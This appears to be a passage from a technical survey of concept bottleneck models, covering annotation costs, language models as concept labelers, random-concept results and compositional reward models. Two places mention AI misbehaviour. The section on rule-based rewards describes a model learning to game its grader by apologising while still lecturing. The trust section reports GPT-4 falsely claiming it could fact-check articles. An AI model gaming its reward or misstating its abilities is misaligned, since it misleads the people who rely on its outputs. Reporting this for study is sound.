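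Clean labels are expensive because every image must be checked for every concept. The original CUB data cover 312 attributes in 11,788 photographs, or about 3.7 million judgments. Kumar and colleagues paid roughly 4 cents for each face label that three workers agreed on, and at that price CUB would cost nearly $150,000. The number of judgments is still a constraint when an AI model does the labeling. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, a model checked images in grids of 25, but the researchers still stopped at 1,000 images per concept. Koh and colleagues point out that in medicine, labeling concepts can be easier than collecting more images. A doctor who is already reading an x-ray can add a few findings with little extra work, whereas another x-ray may require another procedure on a patient.

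Annotating a small share of the images and estimating the labels for the rest can save money. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimates each unannotated image's concept labels by averaging those of the annotated images that most resemble it, giving closer matches more weight. Detectors trained only on these estimates tended to respond to irrelevant parts of the picture. The method therefore makes a second estimate by comparing each concept's internal representation with every region of the image, and adds a penalty when the two estimates disagree.

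Hu and colleagues report that when 10 percent of the images were annotated, concept accuracy across four datasets averaged 2.44 points below that of the best fully annotated model, and task accuracy averaged 3.93 points below. The gap was larger on CUB, where concept accuracy was 90.9 percent compared with 96.4, and task accuracy was 67.7 percent compared with 79.8.

CUB is also an odd dataset for testing a shortage of annotations, because the method is given the species label for every training photograph. A developer could annotate one photograph of each species and copy its concept values to the rest. AwA2 has the same weakness, because its attributes come from a table with one row per kind of animal. Skin lesions are a more realistic case, since two lesions with the same diagnosis can look different. On the skin lesion data, concept accuracy was 73.7 percent with a tenth of the annotations,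 compared with 77.2 percent for the best fully annotated model, and task accuracy was 70.1 percent, compared with 75.9 percent.

Debole and colleagues start from a large network that has already learned to represent images, and keep it fixed. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space, with similar images close together. For each concept, they fit a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value at a new point from the annotated points around it. The influence of an annotated image a on a new image b shrinks with the distance between them, in proportion to

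exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2ρ²),

where ρ is a length that the method learns from the data. Far from any annotated image, the prediction becomes uncertain. The researchers used this to choose what to annotate next. They began with 40 fully annotated images and added 60 more in each of five rounds, asking only about the concepts that the method was least sure of.

The table shows concept F1 scores after all 340 images. These scores average performance on "present" and "absent", so always answering "absent" on CUB would score about 0.44. The ranges cover two image networks. CLIP, a vision-language model, learned from images paired with text, and DINO learned from images alone.

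| Dataset | Images annotated | Ordinary CBM, same number of images | Best method using no human annotations | Debole and colleagues | Ordinary CBM, all annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB birds | 7% | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.82–0.89 | 0.86 |
| Computer-drawn shapes | 0.71% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 1.4% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.65–0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.65 |

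With a few hundred annotated images, the method beat both alternatives on every dataset. Its probabilities were also much more trustworthy, with a calibration error (the gap between stated confidence and how often the prediction is right) of 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for ordinary bottleneck models. The bird result again benefits from annotations that are the same for a whole species. On faces, where annotations vary from picture to picture, the results were still clearly worse than with full annotation.

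Much of the gain probably comes from the pretrained network. With DINO, a plain linear probe trained on the same number of images matched or slightly beat the Gaussian processes on faces and skin lesions. Probing did badly in 2020 on networks trained for a single task, but it is a sensible first attempt for a developer with a strong general-purpose network and a few hundred annotated images.

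## Getting image concepts without human annotation

Many developers can't get even a few hundred annotated images, because the annotators would have to be experts or because nobody has decided which concepts matter. Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used pretrained AI models in place of human annotators. In one approach, a language model proposes phrases and a vision-language model scores how well each phrase fits each image. The other approach finds recurring features in the images first and then names them. Both produce accurate classifiers with named concepts, but it is much less certain that the concept values measure what their names describe.

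### Starting with phrases

In *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*, Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) built a list of phrases by closely following an earlier method, Label-free CBM. They gave a language model (GPT-3 or Llama 2) three prompts for each class: one asking for the most important features for recognising the class, one for things commonly seen around it, and one for a one-sentence generalisation.

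They also took phrases from ConceptNet, a free database of everyday associations between words, and deleted those longer than 30 letters. Then they used a language network to turn the phrases and class names into lists of numbers, and compared their meanings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They deleted any phrase that scored above 0.85 against a class name, since a concept that nearly repeats the class name would put the answer into the description. They also deleted near-duplicates, which scored above 0.9 against another phrase.

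The next step is to score the remaining phrases against the images. CLIP has one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of typically 512 numbers, and training gives an image and its caption similar embeddings. The score of phrase t_j on image x is

c_j = cos(E_image(x), E_text(t_j)).

CLIP scores how well an image matches a phrase, so a photograph of a zebra should score higher for "black and white stripes" than for "long trunk". *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares what different methods do with these scores. LaBo and the annotation-free version of Post-hoc CBM feed them directly to the label predictor, so CLIP has to run on every new image. Label-free CBM adds a layer to another image network and trains that layer to reproduce the scores, so the finished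 model doesn't need CLIP.

VLG-CBM gets its labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector that draws a box around anything in an image that matches a phrase. The result is a yes-or-no label with a location. VLG-CBM uses the boxes to discard poor detections. It can also add cut-outs of the boxed regions to the training images, which helps the concept detector recognise a concept without relying on the background. In all four methods, the label predictor is usually a linear layer, often with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

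Phrases that are irrelevant or describe nothing visible can get through the filtering and affect the answer. The lists are also long. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) reports that Label-free CBM had 4,521 concepts for ImageNet's 1,000 classes and used an average of 4,238 of them per image. That is more than a hundred times the 32 concepts that Ramaswamy and colleagues proposed as an upper limit for readers. However, the model classified 78.1 percent of images correctly, close to the original network's 80.9 percent.

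### Starting with features

Choosing phrases in advance assumes that the image network has learned something corresponding to each of them. Schrodi and colleagues avoid this assumption by looking for patterns in the network's internal activity. Let A be a table with a row for each image and a column for each unit in the network. Their method looks for two smaller tables, U and C, that minimise

‖A − UCᵀ‖².

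Each column of C is a pattern of activity that serves as a candidate concept, and U records how strongly each image shows each pattern. Schrodi and colleagues require all the entries to be zero or positive. A sparse autoencoder solves a similar problem with a neural network that lets only a few patterns be active at once. Neither method needs names for the concepts. As a check, the researchers erased the saw blade from a picture of a chainsaw, and the score for the pattern associated with the blade dropped sharply.

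They also added a gate that subtracts a learned threshold from each score and sets negative results to zero. On ImageNet, this left an average of 21 of the 3,000 concepts active per image, and accuracy was 79.0 percent.

Discover-then-Name trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings. CLIP puts images and text in the same space, so each feature can be named after the word whose embedding is closest to it. Every feature gets a name, even when no word fits well, and the developer can't specify the concepts in advance. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* instead extracts features from an end-to-end model. A language model that accepts image input names these features and labels a sample of pictures, which are used to train the concept detectors.

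General-purpose feature dictionaries contain far more concepts than most tasks need. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, select concepts one at a time according to where the current model fails. They start with a fixed image network, a sparse autoencoder and a "teacher", a small end-to-end classifier that uses the same image network. Each round then has four steps:

1. Fit the concepts chosen so far to the teacher's outputs, and call the remaining error R.
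2. Take the images with the largest errors and find the regions that influence the teacher's answer but not the concept model's.
3. List the unused features that are most active in those regions.
4. Add the feature with the highest score s_j = ‖c_jᵀR‖ / ‖c_j‖, where c_j records how active feature j is on every image, and retrain the label predictor.

A feature scores high when its activity varies with the remaining error. On a ten-class task, the eleventh round added a feature for toothed chains, which improved recognition of chainsaws, and the fifteenth added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls. Selection stops when the model's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or stops improving.

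The final label predictor trains on lists of concepts cut off at random points, so it learns to answer from only the first few. This lets it use fewer concepts on easy pictures. The model needed two concepts to exceed 90 percent confidence on one picture of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95 percent on a picture of a polar bear.

Across six image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts on average and was 0.4 points less accurate than its teacher. Choosing features at random took 231 concepts and was 2.1 points less accurate than the teacher. On five of the datasets, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier with access to the whole dictionary. Skin lesions were harder, and the model needed 135 concepts to reach 90 percent of its final accuracy on them, compared with 27 or fewer on three of the other datasets.

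Naming the features is the last step. An automated agent can edit or generate images to test whether a feature responds to colour or shape, for example, which is impractical for thousands of features but feasible for a few dozen. Stammer and colleagues still want a person to check the names, and they leave verifying the agent's proposals to future work. Their method also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises boats by the water around them, a water feature reduces disagreement with the teacher and is likely to be selected.

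### Why random words work

In *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that large sets of random words classified images about as well as attributes proposed by a language model. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) tested two other sets of concepts, random strings of letters and vocabulary from a Wikipedia page on Roman law. Linear bottleneck models using either set exceeded 85 percent accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. The concepts behind individual predictions included "hboxpfschan" and "jurisprudentes".

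The explanation is simple algebra. Let z be an image's embedding, with d numbers. If each of k concept scores is a weighted sum of those numbers, then c = W_c z, where W_c is a table of weights with k rows and d columns. A linear label predictor multiplies the scores by its own weights, W_f. The whole model is therefore

ŷ = W_f c = W_f W_c z = Wz,

where W = W_f W_c. This is an ordinary linear classifier applied to the embedding.

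Suppose an embedding has two numbers, a and b, and the best classifier computes 3a + b. Suppose also that one nonsense string has the score s₁ = a + b and another has s₂ = a − b. The label predictor can then match the best classifier by computing 2s₁ + s₂ = 3a + b.

The same thing happens with an embedding of d numbers. If the list contains d phrases whose scores are not weighted sums of one another, the label predictor can recover the entire embedding and reproduce any linear classifier on it, so the bottleneck no longer limits the information the predictor receives. For an embedding of 512 numbers, 512 such phrases are enough, and developers often use thousands.

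A long list also makes the explanation ambiguous. If a third string has the score s₃ = a, then s₁ + 2s₃ also equals 3a + b. Two models could therefore give the same answer for every image while using different concepts. A score for "striped chest" may still rise with the stripes, but high accuracy is not evidence that it does.

Even fewer than d scores can be enough. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) start from evidence that a network's internal activity varies in far fewer ways than the network has units. They prove that if the activity lies in a flat subspace of m dimensions, m random weighted sums are enough to recover it exactly. This holds even if each sum then passes through a reversible nonlinear function.

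On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random sums. Models using named concepts from common sources did only slightly better than models using the same number of random sums.

### Making the choice of concepts matter

VLG-CBM addresses this by limiting the number of effective concepts, which is the average number of concepts with a nonzero weight for each class. In the two-number example, a limit of one would prevent the model from computing 3a + b, because that requires both s₁ and s₂. With 512 numbers and a limit of five, random phrases are unlikely to combine into a good classifier, so accuracy becomes a more useful test of the concept set. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* extends the idea by counting the concepts that contribute to each decision.

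Limiting the number of concepts per class still allows a large total, because each class can use different ones. If the list contains thousands of phrases, training can also select five whose scores happen to separate the classes, whether or not those scores match what the phrases describe.

Tapli and colleagues instead changed the concept detector to two linear layers separated by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. They trained the detector to reproduce a vision-language model's scores. Because of the ReLU, the whole model no longer reduces to a single linear classifier. On the 100 ImageNet classes, replacing relevant phrases with random strings now lowered accuracy by roughly 25 points.

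But accuracy with relevant phrases was 85.5 percent, so the model with nonsense phrases must still have been right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for guessing. The ReLU also comes before the detector's last linear layer, so that layer and the linear label predictor still combine into a single linear layer. The choice of concepts now affects accuracy, but the model can still get most of its answers right with meaningless concepts.

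Tapli and colleagues also propose a way to judge a concept set before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, after putting all concepts on a common scale, and convert them to positive shares p_j that add up to 1. They then calculate the entropy,

H = −Σ p_j log p_j,

which is low when a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 when all 100 have equal shares. On ImageNet, phrases proposed by GPT-3 had an average entropy of 3.66, equivalent to an even spread over about 39 concepts. Random strings had 4.57, equivalent to about 96.

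The measure worked less well on the CUB birds. Human-chosen attributes such as "striped chest" had an entropy of 4.31 and the Roman law terms 4.49, so the measure barely separated the two. The vision-language model may be poor at recognising fine details of birds. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee correct scores, because a model that confidently picks the wrong concepts would have low entropy too. Tapli and colleagues add that no single threshold works for every vision-language model.

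### Comparing the labels with human annotations

Debole and colleagues tested the labels directly in their 2025 study and published a revised version in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026. They gave every method the concept set that the human annotators had used, so the results depend on how well each method detects the concepts, not how well it chooses them. They measured precision (how often a label is right when the model assigns it) and recall (what share of the correct labels the model finds).

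On computer-drawn shapes, CLIP had the best precision, but it was only 0.32, and its recall was 0.30. The concepts were basic colours and shapes, so the researchers suspect CLIP scored poorly because the artificial pictures were too unlike its training data. On celebrity faces, the best labels came from LLaVA, a language model that can answer questions about images, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.67. On birds, Grounding DINO reached a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90.

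The bird result is surprisingly good, because CUB's annotations describe the whole species, and a detector that uses only what is visible in an image should miss some of those features. Debole and colleagues did not test larger vision-language models, which cost more to run and might produce better labels.

They then trained a classifier with each method. The shapes task was to detect whether a picture contained a red pill, the faces task was to predict gender, and the birds task was to name the species. In the table, the first number is the F1 score for the final answer, and the second is the average area under the curve (AUC) for the concepts. AUC measures how well a detector ranks images with a concept above images without it. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

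| Model | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CBM, human annotations | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| LaBo | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| CBM trained on LLaVA's labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |

Label-free CBM was nearly as good as the human-annotated model at finding red pills and naming birds, and slightly better at predicting gender, but its concept values were much worse on all three tasks. The absolute AUC figures are hard to interpret because random ranking normally scores 0.5, so 0.25 would mean that detectors tended to rank images backwards. That seems unlikely across so many concepts, so the differences between models are more reliable than the absolute figures.

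The size of the concept set also seems to matter. With a much larger set, LaBo had a reported accuracy of 81 percent on CUB, far above its score in Debole and colleagues' comparison. They suspect that long lists let more information through even when the concepts mean nothing. However, they think LaBo did poorly mainly because it was the only model in their comparison without an image network trained on birds.

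### Replacing the label predictor with the correct rule

A label predictor trained on bad concept values can learn to compensate for them. To rule this out, Schmalwasser and colleagues used a synthetic dataset in which every object has a known shape, colour and texture, and a simple rule correctly identifies the object from its true concepts. They trained a model in the usual way, then replaced its label predictor with this rule. If the value called "red" measures redness, the rule should still work. The table gives accuracy in percent.

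| How the concept detectors learned | Concepts | Answer, trained label predictor | Answer, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels on the task's own images | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| True labels on abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| True labels with 25 percent random errors | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP's scores | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3's scores | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO's labels | 85 | 100 | 4 |

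Every trained label predictor was almost perfect. But with Grounding DINO's labels, the correct rule did little better than guessing, which would be right about 3 percent of the time. The detector often failed to find the concepts in these simple drawings. Concept accuracy was still 85 percent, probably because "absent" is usually the right answer here too.

The random errors did very little harm, even though a quarter of the labels were wrong. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that labelling errors push a detector away from the correct solution in proportion to

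E[(c̃(x) − c*(x)) ⊗ z(x)],

where c̃ is the assigned label, c* the true one and z the network's internal activity. The formula multiplies each error by the activity of each unit and averages over the images. Random errors cancel out. But if a model labels "boat" whenever it sees water, the errors coincide with the activity that represents water, and the detector learns to respond to water. Random errors did much more damage in Park and colleagues' experiments on birds, so the cancellation probably depends on having enough examples and concepts that are easy to detect.

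The correlation between errors and internal activity is therefore a possible warning sign, but it can mislead. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation, 0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Schmalwasser and colleagues would prefer it by this measure, but its labels led to the worst result with the correct rule. The size of the errors also matters, and measuring either the correlation or the size requires the true concept values.

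Correct labels can also produce bad detectors if the labelled images differ from those in the actual task. The detectors trained on abstract patterns were right 98 percent of the time on similar patterns but only 77 percent on the actual task. Post-hoc CBM carries this risk when it learns concepts from a separate annotated collection. Developers can check for it without labelling any concepts in their own images, by training a simple classifier to distinguish those images from the annotated ones. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the distance between the two collections is roughly 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier can only guess and 2 when it is always right. In the synthetic tests, this distance had a correlation above 0.9 with the increase in concept errors on the new images.

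Checking labels from a vision-language model still takes some human annotation, and those annotations can also improve the detectors. Debole and colleagues found that the concept accuracy of the Gaussian-process method described earlier kept rising as they added expert annotations, especially when the method selected which ones to request.

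## Concepts for text: language models as annotators

A person can tell in a few seconds whether a review complains about the service, but a developer may need that answer for half a million reviews. Flock, the crowdsourcing system, paid three people to answer each question about every new input. Since 2023, many researchers have used large language models instead. The developer or a language model writes a list of questions. A language model then answers every question for every document, and a simple model such as logistic regression learns how the answers relate to the label. The language model serves as the concept detector, so only the label predictor needs training.

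Suppose the questions are "Does the reviewer praise the food?", "Does the reviewer complain about the price?" and "Does the reviewer mention a long wait?" A review that praises the food and complains about the price becomes (1, 1, 0). If the learned weights are 2, −1 and −1.5, the review scores 2 − 1 = 1, which favours a positive label.

### Using mistakes to find the next concept

In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 both to write the questions and to answer them. Their Text Bottleneck Model starts with no concepts and adds them across 30 rounds. In each round, the method shows GPT-4 training texts that have similar concept values but that the current model gets wrong. If the only concepts are food quality and atmosphere, a three-star review that praises both but calls the menu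 limited looks the same as a five-star review that praises everything. GPT-4 might then propose "menu variety". A second prompt cleans up the wording, and the method keeps the concept only if it improves predictions on a random sample of 100 training texts.

Each concept has a description, a question, a set of allowed answers and a guide to choosing between them. For "build quality" in product reviews, "positive" counts as +1, "negative" as −1, and both "uncertain" and "not applicable" as 0. A zero can mean that the review doesn't mention build quality or both praises and criticises it. GPT-4 is also asked for the passages that support its answer, which makes the answer easier to check.

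The researchers tested the method on 12 datasets, usually with 250 texts for training and 250 for testing. The table gives averages. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples from the task. DeBERTa is a much smaller language model than the GPT models.

| Model | Sentiment, 3 datasets (accuracy, percent) | Numerical ratings, 3 datasets (mean squared error, lower is better) | Other tasks, 6 datasets (accuracy, percent) |
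|---|---|---|---|
| Text Bottleneck Model | 89.6 | 0.67 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4, shown up to 10 examples | 84.0 | 0.78 | 76.5 |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 90.0 | 0.59 | 82.3 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 82.5 | 0.87 | 71.8 |
| Naive Bayes on word counts | 64.3 | 1.78 | 49.4 |

The bottleneck model's lead over GPT-4 on sentiment comes entirely from one dataset of poetry, where it scored 80.0 percent and GPT-4 scored 62.8. On the other two datasets, they were within a point of each other. Its lead on ratings comes from hate speech, and GPT-4's direct ratings were more accurate on both sets of reviews. With 250 test texts, a difference of two or three points on a single dataset could easily be due to chance.

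The method did worst on patents and fake news. On fake news it was right 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 95.0 percent for fine-tuned GPT-3.5. Ludan and colleagues suspect that such tasks don't break down into concepts that a weighted sum can combine. Whether a claim is factual, for example, may depend on when someone made it.

Three of the researchers also judged the concepts for six of the datasets. Of these concepts, 25 percent duplicated an earlier one, 15 percent more or less restated the question the model had to answer, 9 percent were harder to judge than the task itself, 6 percent were subjective, and 1 percent were irrelevant. The poetry concepts had nearly all of these problems, so the model made its biggest gain over GPT-4 in sentiment accuracy using some of its weakest concepts.

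Named concepts helped reveal a shortcut in a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the learned concepts, such as "hypothesis truthfulness", concern only one of the two sentences. Other researchers had already found that models could exploit this dataset by ignoring one sentence in each pair.

### Replacing concepts that turn out badly

A method that only adds concepts can't drop a poor early choice. It also depends on what the language model notices in the few mistakes that fit into a prompt. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, keep the number of concepts fixed and repeatedly try to replace one of them. Their method, BC-LLM, first has a language model extract short phrases from every document, such as "chronic kidney disease". Each attempt at a replacement then has four steps:

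1. Remove one concept and choose a random part of the data, such as half. Find the phrases that best predict the label there, given the remaining concepts.
2. Show these phrases to the language model, which proposes new questions, such as "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
3. Have the language model answer the new questions for every document.
4. Compare the new concept set with the old one on the rest of the data.

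With a single proposed question, the method accepts the replacement with probability

α = min(1, p(y_rest | new concepts) / p(y_rest | old concepts)),

where p is the probability that a model fitted on the first part of the data gives to the correct labels in the rest. If the new set makes those labels twice as probable, the method always accepts it. If it makes them half as probable, the method accepts it half the time. The search therefore visits many concept sets, and it visits the better ones more often. The final prediction averages over them, and the share of sets containing a concept indicates how sure the method is of it.

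Feng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the search converges to the most predictive concepts as the data grow, even if the language model is bad at proposing them. But the proof takes the language model's answers about each concept as given, so more data can help the search discard irrelevant concepts but can't show that the answers about a predictive concept are wrong.

To check whether the method finds the right concepts, the researchers took real hospital notes and simulated an outcome that depended on five facts about each patient, including whether the patient smoked or was unemployed. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the five correct questions. It did not settle on one version of the smoking question, which is reasonable because the different versions had almost identical answers.

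They also worked with a hospital that already had a model for predicting which heart failure patients would be readmitted. That model used laboratory results and other tabular records, and its AUC was 0.60, where 0.5 is random guessing. Adding four concepts from doctors' notes with BC-LLM raised it to 0.64. Choosing the concepts all at once gave 0.59, as did an approach similar to Ludan and colleagues', which added them one at a time based on the model's errors. With only 500 test patients, the 95 percent interval for BC-LLM ran from 0.58 to 0.70, so its advantage is uncertain.

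The clinicians' reactions are more encouraging. On a relevance scale from 1 to 3, four of them gave BC-LLM's concepts an average of 2.5, and no other method's concepts averaged more than 2.1. One concept was substance dependence, which rarely appears in the tabular records. Another was whether anyone had scheduled follow-up appointments, which the hospital could act on.

### Questions as a scientific result

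Sometimes researchers care more about which questions predict the outcome than about the predictions. *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) used yes-or-no questions to study how the brain responds to language. Three people had listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories during functional MRI, which records activity across small regions of the brain. GPT-4 wrote 674 questions, such as "Does the sentence describe a physical action?" Two smaller language models answered them for each ten-word sequence, and a linear model used the answers to predict the recorded brain activity.

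The predictions had an average correlation of 0.116 with the recorded activity. That was 26 percent better than an established interpretable method based on 985 word statistics, and 7 percent worse than the best model using a language network's unnamed internal activity. For one participant, 29 questions gave better predictions than all 985 word statistics. The weights for a question about physical settings were high in regions that neuroscientists already associate with places. Earlier work gave no strong basis for the weights for the question about physical actions, so they may be a new finding.

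Asking a language model 674 questions about every ten-word passage takes a lot of computation, so Benara and colleagues trained a small network to predict all the answers at once. Its answers matched the language model's 88.5 percent of the time, and the brain predictions based on them were almost as good. Each brain prediction draws on many questions and passages, so individual mistakes tend to average out. Those mistakes would matter more to someone reading the answers for a single document.

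*LDIR* (2025) reports that general-purpose versions of this idea often use 9,000 to 10,000 questions, too many for anyone to read through for each document. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) describes a method that groups similar texts, then has a language model write questions that distinguish the groups, with results comparable to those of ordinary embeddings.

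### Finding concepts nobody thought to ask about

When asked for questions, a language model will mostly suggest obvious ones. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) instead starts by looking for patterns in the texts. Its method, HypotheSAEs, trains a sparse autoencoder on text embeddings and selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline. A language model then names each selected feature by comparing texts that activate it strongly with texts that don't activate it at all, as *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) explains. One resulting name was "mentions being surprised or shocked".

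On synthetic data, where the right answers were known, the method's F1 score was at least 0.06 higher than the alternatives' scores. On real data, Movva and colleagues report about twice as many statistically significant findings, with 10 to 100 times less computation than recent methods that rely on language models throughout. They used the method to study online headlines and how the parties' speeches in the US Congress differ.

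The names are hypotheses that need testing on new texts. A name based on the strongest examples may not fit the weaker ones, and a feature can predict clicks only because it correlates with something else. The 2026 follow-up addresses the second problem by letting researchers control for other variables when they select features. For instance, if shocking headlines are mostly about crime, a researcher could test whether shock still predicts clicks among crime stories.

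Sparse autoencoders have had disappointing results in other work. In a later paper, *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that these models may be less effective for acting on concepts people already know but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. If so, a developer who already has a good list of questions would gain little from them.

### Putting named units inside the network

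Having a language model answer every question for every text is impractical for large datasets. One collection of encyclopedia entries has 560,000 training texts, so labelling them for 476 concepts would take about 267 million calls at one call per label. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) avoid this by having ChatGPT write a list of concepts for each class and a smaller network score how similar each text is to each concept. They then add a layer with one unit per concept to a pretrained language network. This layer learns to reproduce the scores, and a linear layer predicts the class from that layer's outputs. Scoring the largest datasets took about 1.6 hours, whereas labelling 1,000 texts per dataset with a language model took 8.8 hours.

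The similarity scores are often wrong, so the researchers correct them before training. If s_i is a text's score for concept i, the corrected score is

s_i, if s_i > 0 and ChatGPT wrote concept i for the text's true class;
0, otherwise.

The table gives test accuracy in percent. The third row gives results for the researchers' version of earlier methods, in which the language model Llama 3 labelled 1,000 texts per dataset.

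| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named units, uncorrected scores | 90.1 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 98.3 |
| Named units, corrected scores | 94.1 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 99.3 |
| Language-model labels | 92.7 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 98.4 |
| Fine-tuned end-to-end network | 94.6 | 97.8 | 95.1 | 99.2 |

With the correction, the concept model almost matches the end-to-end network. But the correction uses each text's true class to decide which concepts are present. Suppose ChatGPT wrote "overpriced" for the negative class. A positive review that calls the restaurant expensive but worth it gets a zero for "overpriced", so the unit learns to respond to high prices only in negative reviews. CUB's species-wide bird annotations have a similar flaw. On three of the four datasets, the model without the correction was less accurate than the one using language-model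 labels.

Sun and colleagues asked online workers how well each unit's name fitted the texts that activated it most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the earlier methods. This test would probably miss the problem with "overpriced", because the texts that activate the unit most are likely to be negative reviews that complain about the price. In another experiment, they switched that unit off, which changed the predicted sentiment of 2,726 Yelp reviews from negative to positive. A separate language network classified 79 percent of these reviews as describing something as overpriced. The unit had apparently been responding to something else in many of the others.

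They also built a version that generates text. A few named units can't hold everything needed to choose the next word, so this version adds unnamed units. The network could learn to rely only on these and ignore the named units. To discourage this, they train a small classifier to detect the concepts from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier fail.

They then tested whether turning up a concept's unit, such as "sport", makes the network write about that concept. Across the four datasets, 76 to 95 percent of the generated texts matched the chosen category, compared with 21 to 69 percent without the extra training. On three of the datasets, the texts were less predictable to another language model than those of an ordinary fine-tuned network. This can be a sign of less fluent writing, but Sun and colleagues consider the differences too small to matter. The concepts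 were the datasets' own labels, such as four news topics, so the experiment shows control over broad categories rather than detailed properties.

*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a small language model to build the concept set, without human labels or annotation by a large model. It adds concepts that are important and easy to identify until the set contains the information the task needs. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) proposes concept layers at several depths of the network, whereas most earlier methods have a single one near the output.

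### Scoring replies when training language models

Developers often train language models to write replies that get high scores from a reward model. An ordinary reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of replies, and its scores come without named reasons. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) splits this judgement into named properties. A language model scores the reply on each property, and logistic regression combines the scores.

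For a choice between replies a and b, such a regression can take the form

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ w_j [s_j(a) − s_j(b)])),

where s_j is the score for property j and w_j its weight. Suppose reply a scores 8 for helpfulness and 5 for readability, reply b scores 6 and 9, and the weights are 1 and 0.3. The sum is 2 − 1.2 = 0.8, so the model predicts that people will prefer a about 69 percent of the time. Fitting adjusts the weights until the predictions match the recorded choices as well as possible. Because the developer chooses the properties, they can leave out ones that shouldn't count, such as length.

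*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that OpenAI has used to train models to handle unsafe requests. Researchers write rules for good and bad behaviour, such as that a refusal should not be judgmental, and a language model grades replies against them. The researchers wanted to avoid relabelling data whenever the desired behaviour changed, and their method needs little human data. It achieved an F1 score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback, because it balanced safety and usefulness better.

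The grader's mistakes matter more when its scores are used to train a language model than when they are used in a classifier. Restaurant reviewers don't know which questions GPT-4 will answer about their reviews, but training pushes a language model towards whatever the grader rewards. If the grader mistakes an apologetic tone for a non-judgmental one, the model may learn to apologise while still lecturing the user. The score for each concept would look good, so someone would have to read the replies to notice the problem.

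### How far to trust the answers

The label predictor in these systems is simple, but the language model that supplies its inputs is as opaque as any end-to-end model. Ludan and colleagues compared GPT-4's concept values with crowd workers' on two datasets. Across concepts, the median correlation was 0.81 for restaurant reviews and 0.32 for fake news, and the median rate of exact agreement was 89 percent and 55 percent, respectively. Some of the fake news concepts required information that GPT-4 didn't have. For example, it generated claims that it could fact-check articles, though it had no access to outside sources. The workers' answers may also explain part of the gap, because the researchers recorded "uncertain" whenever there was no clear majority.

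Even when agreement is good, the language model may be working out the label first and answering to match. GPT-4 classified 98 percent of Amazon reviews correctly when asked directly, so its overall impression of a review could easily influence its answers about build quality. Suppose 80 percent of positive reviews praise the service and 80 percent of negative ones criticise it. An annotator that judged the service only by the review's overall tone would still be right 80 percent of the time.

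The fake news result fits this worry. GPT-4's answers often differed from people's, yet a linear model using them classified about three quarters of the articles correctly. The answers evidently contained useful information, but it may not have been about the concepts in the questions. GPT-4 could also have interpreted the questions consistently but differently from people, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

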